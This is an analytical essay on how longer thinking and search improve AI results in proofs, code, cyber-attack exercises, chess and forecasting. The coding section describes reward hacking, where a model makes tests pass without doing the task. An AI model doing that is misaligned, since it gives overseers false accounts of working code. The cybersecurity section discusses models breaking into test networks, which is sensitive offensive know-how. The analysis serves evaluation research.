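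Some of the remaining problems may have no proof or disproof, because, as Adamczewski notes, a conjecture could be independent of Lean's axioms. Others may need theory that nobody has developed. In May, the AlphaProof Nexus researchers said that problems requiring extensive new theory were further out of reach than the Erdős problems their system had failed to solve.

That boundary has moved quickly since. When Anthropic published its partial result on the Riemann hypothesis in August, it didn't expect Claude's techniques to lead to a full proof. Binder ranked open problems by how often mathematicians mention them in paper titles and abstracts, and found that AI had resolved almost a third of the top 300 in six months, including five of the top ten. The success rate hardly depended on a problem's rank, so the famous problems that remain open are not obviously harder for AI than the obscure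 ones.

The failures would be more informative if OpenAI published how much computation each one used. Better still, it could rerun the same model on a random sample of the unsolved problems with ten and a hundred times the budget. If the model kept finding new proofs as the budget grew, that would show three hours had been too short, while a long stretch without new proofs would suggest a limit in the model or the method.

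### What exact checking leaves out

Lean can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the question mathematicians meant to ask. Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on 236 formal statements of open problems. It settled eight of them and also produced short disproofs of several statements that had been written incorrectly. One of these was meant to state the Poincaré conjecture, which was proved in 2003, but it lacked a hypothesis.

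Such errors distort the results of a search, because a faulty statement is often easier to settle than the real one. Suppose 2% of the statements are wrong, and a system settles all of those and 10% of the rest. About 17% of its successes would involve faulty statements, even though Lean had correctly accepted every proof. More attempts wouldn't remove these errors. Short statements in familiar terms carry less risk. The formal version of OpenAI's partial result on the Riemann hypothesis is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function. Human reviewers found no faulty statements among the 44 integer-sequence conjectures that AlphaProof Nexus resolved. In the October release as a whole, 42% of the results had a complete Lean certificate, but four days later nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

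Proofs written in prose have the same difficulty. Google DeepMind ran Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems listed as open, and human graders judged 200 of its candidate solutions. A summary of *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* reports that 63 were technically correct, but only 13 addressed the problem Erdős had intended. *LeanMarathon* (2026) presents formal proof as the way to close this gap. Lean would have caught the 137 wrong solutions. It would have excluded the 50 correct solutions to unintended problems only if somebody had first written the intended question correctly in Lean, which takes the same kind of judgement the graders used.

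A proof checker also can't determine whether a question is worth asking. Adamczewski warns that most of the integer-sequence conjectures have probably received little attention. One prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them, and nearly half concern sequences whose encyclopedia entries list no references. Binder's ranking shows that AI also solves problems mathematicians care about, but mathematicians chose those problems long before any model attempted them.

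The mathematician Collas (2026) argues that the product of mathematical work is human understanding, and that theorems and proofs were always by-products. On that view, a count of solved problems measures only part of what mathematicians want from more thinking time, and there is no exact test for the rest. A system searching for good questions would have to rely on people or a learned judge, and a long search risks over-optimising for their judgements.

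## Code and cybersecurity: answers that can be tested

Most programs have no proof of correctness, so programmers run them to find out whether they work. A model with access to a computer can do the same. Running a program gives the model information it couldn't get by thinking longer, because the result depends on how the machine, the libraries and the existing code behave.

Suppose a shop's monthly report crashes and a model has to fix it. The model reads the code, edits the function that calculates the average order and runs the tests. One test stops with a division by zero, and the error message gives the line and the customer, who placed no orders that month. The model adds code to handle such customers and runs the tests again. This time the crash is gone, but another test fails because the report shows a zero where the accounts department expects a blank. The model changes the output,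 every test passes and it submits the fix. Each round removes a mistake that would otherwise have affected all the later work.

Running code also helps to locate a mistake. If a calculation of 1,000 steps goes wrong somewhere, printing the value at the midpoint shows which half contains the error, as long as the model can recognise a correct value there. Repeating this on the faulty half finds the step in about ten checks, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A model without tools has to carry out the steps itself, and Yiu found that accuracy collapses on this kind of work.

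In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, being told whether an answer was correct helped models much less on SWE-Bench Pro than on Humanity's Last Exam. This may be because the models could test their own work on SWE-Bench Pro but had no tools on Humanity's Last Exam.

### What a passing test leaves open

Unlike a proof, which can cover every input, a test usually covers only one. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8×10¹⁹ possible inputs, so a thousand tests leave nearly all of them untried, and a wrong program can pass.

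*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) measured how often passing fixes are wrong on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports where a fix counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. It looked for inputs where a passing fix behaved differently from the developers' own fix. Of the fixes that differed, 28.6% were judged wrong. The study estimated that 11% of all passing fixes were wrong, which made the scores of the tools it examined 6.4 points too high on average.

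Those two figures give a rough value for f, the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts. If 6.4 points are 11% of the passing fixes, the tools passed the tests on about 58% of problems and actually solved about 52%. They passed the tests on 6.4 points of the 48% they didn't solve, so f is about 6.4/48, or 13%.

More tests would help less than one might hope. SWE-bench runs only some of each project's tests, and running all of them would still have missed 11 of the 22 fixes that the study judged wrong. If that holds generally, the full set would cut f to between 6% and 7%. The imperfect-checker formula then gives the chance that a fix is right when a system keeps making fresh attempts until one passes:

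| Chance that one attempt is right | Passing fix is right, usual tests | Passing fix is right, all tests |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 88% | 94% |
| 10% | 46% | 63% |
| 1% | 7% | 13% |

The tests are good enough for problems that the model usually solves but nearly useless for those it rarely solves. The estimate dates from March 2025 and the tools are old, so today's f may be quite different. It could be higher, since Iyengar found that wrong programs from stronger models pass tests more often. An agent that reads its errors and revises is more likely to find a correct fix than one that starts afresh each time. But revising until a particular test passes can also raise f, because it is sometimes easier to make the test pass without repairing the program.

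The same arithmetic applies when developers use tests as the reward in training. Suppose a test expects a function to return 7 for one particular input. A program that returns 7 for that input without calculating anything earns the same reward as one that does the calculation, and training makes both kinds of program more likely. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for earning the reward without doing the task. On problems where only 1% of attempts are right, an f of 13% would mean that 93% of the rewarded attempts were wrong. Hard problems with weak tests are therefore a bad source of training data, even though developers most want improvement on hard problems.

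Tests also don't measure whether other programmers can understand the code and change it later. METR reviewed four contributions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet to large open-source projects, all of which had passed their tests, and judged none fit to merge. That is a tiny sample from an old model, but with any model, a search guided only by tests doesn't select for qualities the tests don't measure.

### Rebuilding whole programs

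Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark built with METR, gives models a lot of time and an unusually good way to check their work. A model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It can run the original on any input and see the output, so it can answer almost any question about what the program should do. It also gets the documentation, some example tests and a tool that scores its code on those tests as it works.

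A solution counts only if its output matches the original program's exactly on every test. On average, 34% of the tests are hidden from the models, so a table of memorised answers would fail. Epoch AI scores the code in a separate environment that doesn't contain the original program, so a model can't pass by submitting a thin wrapper around it. When the testers explicitly told agents to cheat, none succeeded.

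Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. At $100 an hour and 40 hours a week, the engineer would cost $8,000 to $68,000, so the model cost 0.4% to 3% as much. In Redwood Research's terms, most of the money paid for a larger task rather than for more thinking about a small one.

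The gotree attempt counts as a failure because its best versions passed only 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Requiring every test to pass can hide a lot of progress. If a program has a 99.9% chance of passing each of 2,000 tests, and the tests are independent, it passes all of them only 14% of the time. To pass them all 90% of the time, its chance of failing each test must be below 1 in 19,000. A model could therefore spend days improving a program while its official score stayed at zero, and a graph of solved tasks would show a plateau. Real tests tend to fail together, which makes the effect smaller.

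Many software benchmarks allow between $1 and $10 per task. A single run of one of the largest MirrorCode tasks cost $2,600, and the model worked for 19 days without help. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) ranked Opus 4.7 first, with 56% of tasks solved. The leaderboard now allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt.

It isn't clear where returns on these tasks level off. axisofordinary (2026), in *Links for 2026-04-12*, relays Epoch AI's announcement that models were still making progress on the harder tasks when they reached their token limits. Epoch AI thought Claude Opus 4.6 would plausibly rebuild Pkl, a programming language, with a larger budget. That is a forecast from unfinished runs, so it is weaker evidence than a completed run.

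Even so, the result contrasts with SWE-Bench Pro, where scores at the largest budgets rose only about 1 point per tenfold increase in budget. The difference probably comes from how precisely each task defines success. A bug report leaves some behaviour unspecified, and once a fix passes the tests the model wrote, the model has little reason to continue. In MirrorCode, it can always compare another output with the original. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes such tasks as "especially well-suited for runtime hill-climbing", meaning improvement by small measured steps while the model works.

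A reader commented under Epoch AI's newsletter that most of the programs are collections of standard functions with little architecture, so the tasks split into pieces of the right size for a language model. This is a fair objection to applying the results to software in general. The programs' structure helps explain why long runs work here, since a model can finish and test one function, keep it, and move on to the next, much as a prover keeps a checked lemma. Models may also have memorised the original programs, which are open source and were probably in their training data. Epoch AI found that models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on some they did show signs of having memorised, but it can't rule out that memory helped.

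A larger project similarly relied on tests. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions, over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions for just under $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines and can build a bootable version of Linux. Epoch AI points out that whether a model could write one as efficient as commonly used compilers is a separate question. A test suite that only passes or fails a program doesn't measure that efficiency.

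### Searching for a better score

Some programming goals have no pass mark. A program can nearly always run a little faster or use a little less memory, and a computer can measure the improvement. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, searches for programs that score better on such goals. It starts with a working program and an evaluator that scores it. A language model proposes changes, and the evaluator runs each new version. The system keeps good versions in a pool and picks the next round's starting points from it. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for Volker Strassen's 1969 method applied twice.

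A simple calculation shows why building on earlier versions matters. Suppose a system instead wrote N programs independently and kept the best. If ties don't occur, the chance that the k-th program beats all the earlier ones is 1/k, so the expected number of times that the system finds a new best is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N ≈ ln N + 0.58.

If programs are generated independently, a new best score appears on average about 5 times in the first hundred programs, 10 times in the first ten thousand and 14 times in the first million. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds only about 2.3 improvements, whatever the distribution of scores. AlphaEvolve starts from the best programs so far, which makes later attempts better than earlier ones, so improvements can keep arriving more often than this.

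The objective itself eventually limits the gains. If a program spends 80% of its running time in the part that the system may change, making that part ten times faster speeds up the whole program by a factor of 3.6, and even an infinitely fast replacement would make it only five times faster. A search can also settle on a design that no small change improves, although a very different design would do better.

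Epoch AI recommends optimisation problems as benchmarks because they can keep measuring progress after a model matches the best human result. AlgoTune, for example, measures how much a model can speed up general-purpose numerical programs. The score has to include correctness as well as speed, because a program can run faster by skipping some of its work. A model that searches harder for speed is more likely to find a program that exploits any gap in the correctness tests.

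### Cybersecurity

An attempt to break into a computer system has a clear outcome, because the attacker either gains control or doesn't. In the usual exercises, the model has to obtain a piece of hidden text or reach a specified part of a network. It can hardly do so by accident, so the share of false successes, f, is close to zero. A success after a hundred failed attempts is therefore as trustworthy as one on the first attempt, which isn't true of a bug fix that finally passes a weak test suite. Partial progress also lasts, because a model that has gained access to one machine can start its next step from there.

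According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, extra token budget rarely changed results until recently, because models lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes. Together with the security company Irregular, AISI found that models released since November 2025 could make use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budget. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. At a limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60.

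Larger token budgets produce more successes but can use more tokens for each one. Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This starts high, because very short runs almost never succeed, then falls as the budget grows, and later rises again as the extra tokens go to runs that will fail anyway. AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If every run used its full budget, the smaller limit would take 40 million tokens per success and the larger one 167 million. This doesn't mean short runs can replace long ones, because their successes may all come on easy tasks.

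Larger token budgets also helped substantially on longer attacks. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a company network, and on a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no plateau. Better models made a bigger difference. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps of the company attack, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. On the industrial system, even the newest models averaged fewer than 1.5 steps.

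In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. AISI then spent five months building a much harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had compromised the network without human help in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

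| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run used 73.1 million tokens. At the same price per token, the $50 run would have used about 22 million, so a test that stopped at 10 million would probably have recorded no successes. Once both models succeed every time, the success rate can't distinguish them, but the newer one completed the test for 39% of the older one's cost.

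The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what public users can do. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists further caveats from AISI's technical report. A network set-up error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The systems lacked recent security updates, and one built-in Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was also small, with no real users or cloud services. However, AISI thinks a larger budget, better supporting software or a person steering the model could have improved the results.

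For the value of long search, the most important condition is that nobody was defending the network. It had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI responded to signs of an attack, so a failed attempt cost the model little beyond time and tokens. Suppose instead that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that each failed one gives the defenders a chance d of noticing the attacker and ending the attack. The attacker eventually succeeds with probability

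p / (p + (1 − p)d).

This is the imperfect-checker formula with d in place of f. If p is 0.001 and the defenders catch one failed attempt in a hundred, the attacker succeeds 9% of the time, however large the budget. Thinking longer before each attempt could still raise p, but the gains from trying more often would plateau. A perfect score on Zero Energy may therefore overstate what the models could do against an organisation that watches its network closely.

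Defenders can't interrupt a search that runs on the attacker's own computers, such as one for unknown flaws in a product anyone can buy. Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark covers such flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the hardest category, Elite.

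## Games: search against an opponent

A chess player can't take back a bad move the way an intruder on an undefended network can retry a failed attempt, and the opponent is looking for weaknesses. The effect of extra thinking time has also been measured longest in games, because anyone with a chess program can play two copies against each other, give one twice as much time, and count the results.

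### Looking ahead

A chess program considers its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those, and so on. These lines of play form the game tree. The program usually can't follow a line to the end of the game, so it stops at some depth and uses an evaluation function to estimate who is winning. It then works backwards, assuming each side picks its best move.

If every chess position had 30 legal moves, ten half-moves (five by each player) would lead to 590 trillion positions. Even at millions of positions per second, an engine that searched every move would get no further than 8 to 10 half-moves, according to an estimate in the documentation of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines. Stockfish gets much deeper by skipping most moves that look poor and following important ones, such as checks, further than the rest. At great depth, version 15.1 effectively considers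 about 1.5 moves per position, so 50 half-moves take about 640 million positions. Because it skips moves, it sometimes misses a short checkmate that a full search would find.

If an engine effectively considers B moves per position, it must search about B^d positions to reach a depth of d half-moves. Doubling the search therefore adds log 2 / log B half-moves, which is 0.2 if B is 30 and 1.7 if B is 1.5. This gain is the same however long the original search was, and each extra half-move multiplies the thinking time by about B.

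A learned evaluation can also decide where to look. In systems modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, a neural network estimates the value of each position and gives every move a probability. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, describes a system of this kind. Each search starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move *a* with the highest value of

Q(a) + 1.5 × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a)),

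where Q(a) is the average result found for that move so far, P(a) is the network's probability for it, N is the number of visits to the position and N(a) the number of visits to the move. Suppose the search has visited a position 100 times. The network's favourite move has a probability of 0.6, 80 visits and an average result of 0.1, so it scores 0.21. A less likely move has a probability of 0.1, 4 visits and an average result of 0.2. It scores 0.50 and gets the next visit. If it then turns out badly, its average falls and the search returns to the favourite. Moves that the network considers hopeless get hardly any visits.

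### Elo ratings and the value of a doubling

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players. A player rated R should score, on average,

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opponent − R)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With a lead of 100 points, E is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 64%. A lead of 200 points means 76% and a lead of 400 means 91%. Only differences have a meaning, so ratings from separate groups of opponents aren't comparable.

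In 2017, DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that had learned entirely by playing against itself, reached a rating of 5,185 with search, far beyond any human. Without search, when it played whichever move its network gave the highest probability, it was still a strong player but was rated 3,055. That was below the 3,739 of the earlier AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

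Braun's much smaller chess system, from September 2026, rated 1,658 without search, 2,456 with 100 searches per move, 2,925 with 1,000, 3,114 with 10,000 and 3,251 with 100,000. Each doubling of searches added about 141 points between 100 and 1,000, about 57 between 1,000 and 10,000, and about 41 between 10,000 and 100,000. The system also ran more searches in parallel at the larger budgets, which may have made each search slightly less useful.

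Conventional engines show the same decline. The forum thread *Elo points gain from doubling time* reports that an early version of Stockfish gained 205 Elo points from searching seven half-moves instead of six, and 129 from searching ten instead of nine. *Doubling of time control* reports a 2016 test in which the engine Komodo 9.3 gained 144 points from the first doubling of time and 133 from the second.

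In October 2021, the chess programmer Ed Schröder matched engines against copies of themselves that had twice as much time per move. The table gives some of the gains reported in rebel13.nl's *time odds matches*, with each engine's approximate rating.

| Engine | Rating | 1 to 2 seconds | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 to 16 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stockfish 14 | 3700 | +38 | +35 | +15 | +24 |
| Stockfish 11 | 3500 | +88 | +81 | +74 | +54 |
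| Wasp 1.02 | 2900 | +120 | +106 | +89 | +71 |
| Fruit 2.1 | 2700 | +121 | +114 | +124 | +112 |

The strongest engine gained least. For most engines, each doubling tended to add less than the one before, though Fruit's gains barely fell.

### Training in place of search

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) studied how training and search can replace each other in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Once a model had begun to improve, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points, until play was nearly perfect. An agent with twice its opponent's computation won roughly two-thirds of its games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago.

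Jones then varied the size of the search, from 1 to 512 positions per move. On the 9×9 board, ten times as much training could replace about fifteen times as much search at the same playing strength. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in search is worth about a fiftyfold increase in training, far less than the 10,000-fold increase Ord read from OpenAI's graphs. Jones was surprised that the Hex rate was so close to one-to-one, since search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to prepare for all of them.

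Jones also describes a toy model that gives nearly the same results. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation, and the highest number wins. A player with n times the opponent's computation wins with probability n/(n + 1), which is two thirds when n is 2. That is an Elo lead of 400 × log₁₀ n, or 120 points for every doubling, however much computation both players already have. Fruit came close to this rate in Schröder's test, while Stockfish 14 gained between an eighth and a third of it.

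### Why the gains shrink

An engine that already plays almost perfectly gains little from more thinking time. In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta proved that 8×8 draughts (checkers in American English) is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. They worked out every ending with ten pieces or fewer, then searched forward from the start until they reached those endings. A perfect draughts program therefore scores 50% against a perfect opponent, however long it searches. It could still win more often against weaker players by choosing the drawn positions they find hardest, but that requires knowledge of the opponents rather than deeper search for the correct result.

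Hex also has a known ceiling, at least on boards up to 9×9, where a program called MoHex plays perfectly. Jones set MoHex's rating to zero, and the trained models' curves flatten at that rating. Nobody has solved chess, so its ceiling is unknown.

Draws can make gains look smaller than they are. Stockfish's documentation gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner scored 58.5%, a lead of 60 Elo points. In the 21 decisive games alone, it scored 90%, equivalent to a lead of 391 points. Engines draw more when they think longer, so the same superiority produces a smaller Elo lead. In *Pre-release study about draw rates and diminishing returns*, a copy of Stockfish 14 given twelve times as much thinking time as its opponent drew all twelve games.

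Adam Hair measured this effect on the engine Gaviota in the forum thread *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*. Doubling the search from 2,000 positions per move gained 194 Elo points, and doubling it from 128,000 gained 124. With draws excluded, the gains were 265 and 245, so most of the decline disappeared.

Leaving out draws has its own problem, because near perfect play a draw may be the right result. Starting from positions where one side already has an advantage is a better test, since the defender has to play well to draw. *Useful data*, a collection of measurements by Stockfish's developers, reports matches in which Stockfish 14 had up to eight times as long as Stockfish 17. The engines played from both balanced and unbalanced openings, with 10 or 60 seconds per game plus a small addition for each move.

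The developers also use a measure that almost eliminates the effect of draws. The engines play each opening twice, with colours swapped, and the measure compares how many pairs each engine won, ignoring level pairs. Its points aren't on the Elo scale, so only the percentage declines in the last column are comparable between measures.

| Openings and measure | Stockfish 14's gain from 8 times the time, short control | Same gain, longer control | Decline |
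|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Balanced, Elo | 123 | 64 | 48% |
| Unbalanced, Elo | 183 | 118 | 36% |
| Balanced, pairs of games | 193 | 157 | 19% |
| Unbalanced, pairs of games | 202 | 171 | 15% |

Draws therefore account for more than half of the apparent decline, but the gains still shrink by 15–19% after correcting for them. Draws also make progress between versions look smaller. Computer Chess Index (2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 395 points above Stockfish 11 at its shortest time control, but only 225 above at its longest.

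Near-perfect play doesn't explain the rest for Stockfish 14, because it was too far behind Stockfish 17 to have been close to perfect. At the longer time control, from unbalanced openings, Stockfish 17 led by 164 points with equal time and by 46 when Stockfish 14 had eight times as long. The developers estimate that Stockfish 14 would need about 16 times as long to match Stockfish 17, compared with 6 times at the short time control.

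The remaining explanation is that the evaluation misjudges positions that search can't resolve. In a fortress, for example, one side has more pieces but can't break through. An evaluation that counts pieces will score the position as winning at the end of every line, and searching ten half-moves deeper only repeats the error. A better evaluation can score the fortress correctly at once. Some of Stockfish 17's lead over Stockfish 14 may come from better search methods, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the evaluation.

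Braun's results come closer to doing that. Braun also trained a network with 13 times fewer parameters to imitate the main one. With 100,000 searches per move, the smaller network had a rating of 2,873, about the same as the main network with only 1,000. If the computation per search is proportional to the number of parameters, the smaller network used about seven times as much computation to reach the same strength. Its rating was still rising, by 176 points for the last tenfold increase in searches. The weak evaluation had therefore increased the computation needed to improve, but had not yet stopped the improvement.

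### Language models at the chessboard

A language model playing chess usually has no search program, so it has to write out the lines it considers and keep track of the pieces in its own text. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 50 models, first against an opponent that moved at random. Most couldn't beat it consistently. Raising effort from low to high improved the reasoning models' scores by up to 20%. OpenAI's o4-mini made serious blunders on 11.2% of its moves at low effort and 4.2% at medium. Parallel thinking helped much less. A medium-effort model given three or five low-effort proposals played about as well as one working alone. The best model tested against a real engine, o3 at low effort, had a rating of only about 758.

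Newer models play far better. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, October 2026) estimates ratings of 2,071 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2,201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, both at high effort. The median grandmaster rates 2,730 on the same scale. Chess Bench LLM's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a small public leaderboard, has results at several effort settings.

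| Model | Low | Medium | High | Xhigh |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 523 | 464 | 378 | 501 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,225 | 1,507 | 1,587 | 1,495 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,758 | 2,025 | 2,124 | – |

GPT-5.5 gained nothing from higher effort, although it rated only 103 with thinking turned off. Sol's gain from low to high is probably real, but its drop at xhigh is well within the margin of error. Gemini's ratings at low and high are based on five and six games. Sol's rating at high effort is almost 500 points below the one from Bhaskar and colleagues, who used different opponents and a different rating scale, so effort settings can be compared only within one leaderboard. On this leaderboard, an OpenAI model from 2023 that doesn't reason rates 1,643, slightly above Sol at high effort, so familiarity with chess from training can evidently help as much as a lot of thinking.

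Token limits can distort such tests. An outside organisation audited Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) and found that several Claude configurations often ran out of tokens before submitting a move. Since October 2026, the benchmark has allowed a million tokens per puzzle and prompted models that use them all to answer immediately. Epoch AI also tested five people, each on a random sample of 20 puzzles. A player rated 2400 solved 75% at two minutes each, while one rated 1700 solved 47% and took more than three times as long.

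Bhaskar and colleagues used the extra thinking during training. Their small model, QUEEN, reads the board through a network taken from a strong chess engine. In each round of training, QUEEN analysed the positions after three promising moves, and a second language model combined those analyses into one. QUEEN then learned to produce the combined version directly, with Stockfish filtering out the mistakes. Seven rounds raised QUEEN's rating from 1,782 to 2,697, well above the ratings of the much larger general models.

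### Hidden cards and other players

In chess, both players see the whole board, so a position's value doesn't depend on what anyone believes, but in poker the value of a bet can depend on the opponent's beliefs. If the pot is $100 and a player with a worthless hand bets another $100, the bluff wins $100 when the opponent folds and loses $100 when the opponent calls. Calling risks $100 to win $200, so it pays only if more than a third of the player's bets in this situation are bluffs. The opponent will call if they believe the player bluffs more often than that, and fold if they believe the player bluffs less often. The same bet with the same cards can therefore be worth plus or minus $100, and searching further ahead from the player's own cards can't determine which.

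A poker program has to plan for every hand it might hold, and bluff just often enough that the opponent can't profit from adjusting. In 2015, University of Alberta researchers computed such a strategy for two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. It was so close to perfect that a lifetime of play wouldn't be enough to beat it reliably, so extra computation can stop helping even in a game with hidden information. Search during play still helps in larger versions of poker. Libratus, which beat four professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em in 2017, recalculated its strategy during each hand. Its six-player successor, Pluribus, looked ahead by assuming that each player could choose among several strategies for the rest of the hand, because assuming a single fixed strategy would have made it easy to exploit.

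In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average, whatever the opponent does. With more players, that guarantee disappears. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time, so the success of an attack may depend on whether a neighbour keeps a promise. Programs trained only against copies of themselves could do badly among players with human habits, because they had trained against different behaviour. Meta's Cicero (2022) instead used a model of human play to predict the other players' moves and kept its own plans close to what people would expect. It finished in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. If a program's model of the other players is wrong, searching longer improves its plan against the predicted behaviour, which may not help against the real players.

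Language models now play games of this kind too. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* describes tests in poker and in Werewolf, where players try to identify hidden enemies from what people say and how they vote. The Werewolf leaderboard of January 2026 lists each model's rating and its average cost per game. The leaderboard compares different models, so it doesn't show how much any one model gains from thinking longer.

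### What the rules provide

The rules of chess or Hex are a perfect simulator. They define every legal move, its exact consequences and who has won, and a program can try a line and take it back with very little computation. Braun's system played through an estimated 100 billion simulated searches in training, on hardware rented for $43.20. Proof assistants provide something similar for mathematics, and running code provides part of it, but a long-term plan in business or politics has no such simulator. The steep returns of game engines are therefore weak evidence about planning in those fields. Even in chess, extra thinking brings much less regular gains for language models that keep the board in their own text.

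Elo also measures success against opponents, so returns can seem to last longer than they would on a task with an absolute score. Suppose the random numbers in Jones's toy model lie between 0 and 1. The best of 100 draws averages 0.990 and the best of 200 averages 0.995. The player with 200 draws wins two thirds of the games, even though its best number is only half a percent higher on average. That advantage is useful in chess, but a delivery company would save very little by making its routes half a percent shorter.

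## Forecasting: the limit set by missing information

A chess position and the rules determine the best move, so a program with enough computation could always find it. But a question about the future may depend on facts that the forecaster can't get. Suppose judges have already voted on a case, but their votes are secret until the court announces its ruling on Friday. A model can study the judges' past decisions and the questions they asked at the hearing, and longer thinking may help it weigh those clues correctly. Once it has drawn every valid conclusion from them, more reasoning won't reveal how the judges voted.

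### The Brier score

Forecasters usually state a probability, and the most common way to grade it is the Brier score. This is the average, over all the questions, of the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Let q be the best probability that anyone could give on the available information, including what a model learned in training, and let f be the actual forecast. The event happens with probability q, for a score of (1 − f)², and otherwise the score is f². The expected score is therefore

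q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = q − 2qf + f² = q(1 − q) + (f − q)².

Better reasoning can shrink only the second term, the penalty for forecasting a probability other than q. If q is 0.7 and a model forecasts 0.9, its expected score is 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25, no better than always forecasting 0.5. Perfect reasoning would remove the 0.04, but no amount of thinking can reduce the 0.21 without new information.

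New information changes q itself. Suppose a search is equally likely to raise the probability from 0.7 to 0.95 or lower it to 0.45. The average is still 0.7, but the expected value of q(1 − q) falls from 0.21 to about 0.15, a drop that even perfect reasoning about the old evidence could not produce.

Averaging several forecasts helps in a third way, by reducing random variation. If a model's forecasts for one question vary around their mean with a standard deviation of 0.08, that variation adds 0.08², or 0.0064, to its expected score. Averaging ten independent runs removes nine tenths of this. It doesn't remove an error that all the runs share, just as a majority vote doesn't correct a wrong answer that most runs give.

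Raw scores also depend on which questions are asked. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares models with a forecaster who knows only how often such events happen. If 5% of the events happen, a forecaster who always answers 5% scores 0.0475, which looks impressive but takes no insight into any particular question.

### Judgement, research and averaging

*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) measured these gains on 1,417 questions from October 2025. FutureSearch, the researchers' company, archived about 15 million documents so that models could research the questions offline. The table gives Brier scores before and after each change.

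| Change | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Newer version, same evidence | Gemini 3.0 Pro to 3.1 Pro | 0.138 | 0.129 |
| Forecasting advice in the prompt, same evidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.141 | 0.129 |
| Own research instead of supplied summaries | Opus 4.6 | 0.153 | 0.131 |
| Own research instead of supplied summaries | GPT-5.4 | 0.156 | 0.151 |
| Own research instead of supplied summaries | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.141 | 0.143 |
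| Average of four agents instead of the best one | Several | 0.130 | 0.125 |

The biggest improvement came when Opus 4.6 did its own research, but Gemini gained nothing from doing so. Searching helps only if a model finds useful information it didn't already have. The first two rows show that these models could still get more out of the same evidence, although neither row varies thinking time.

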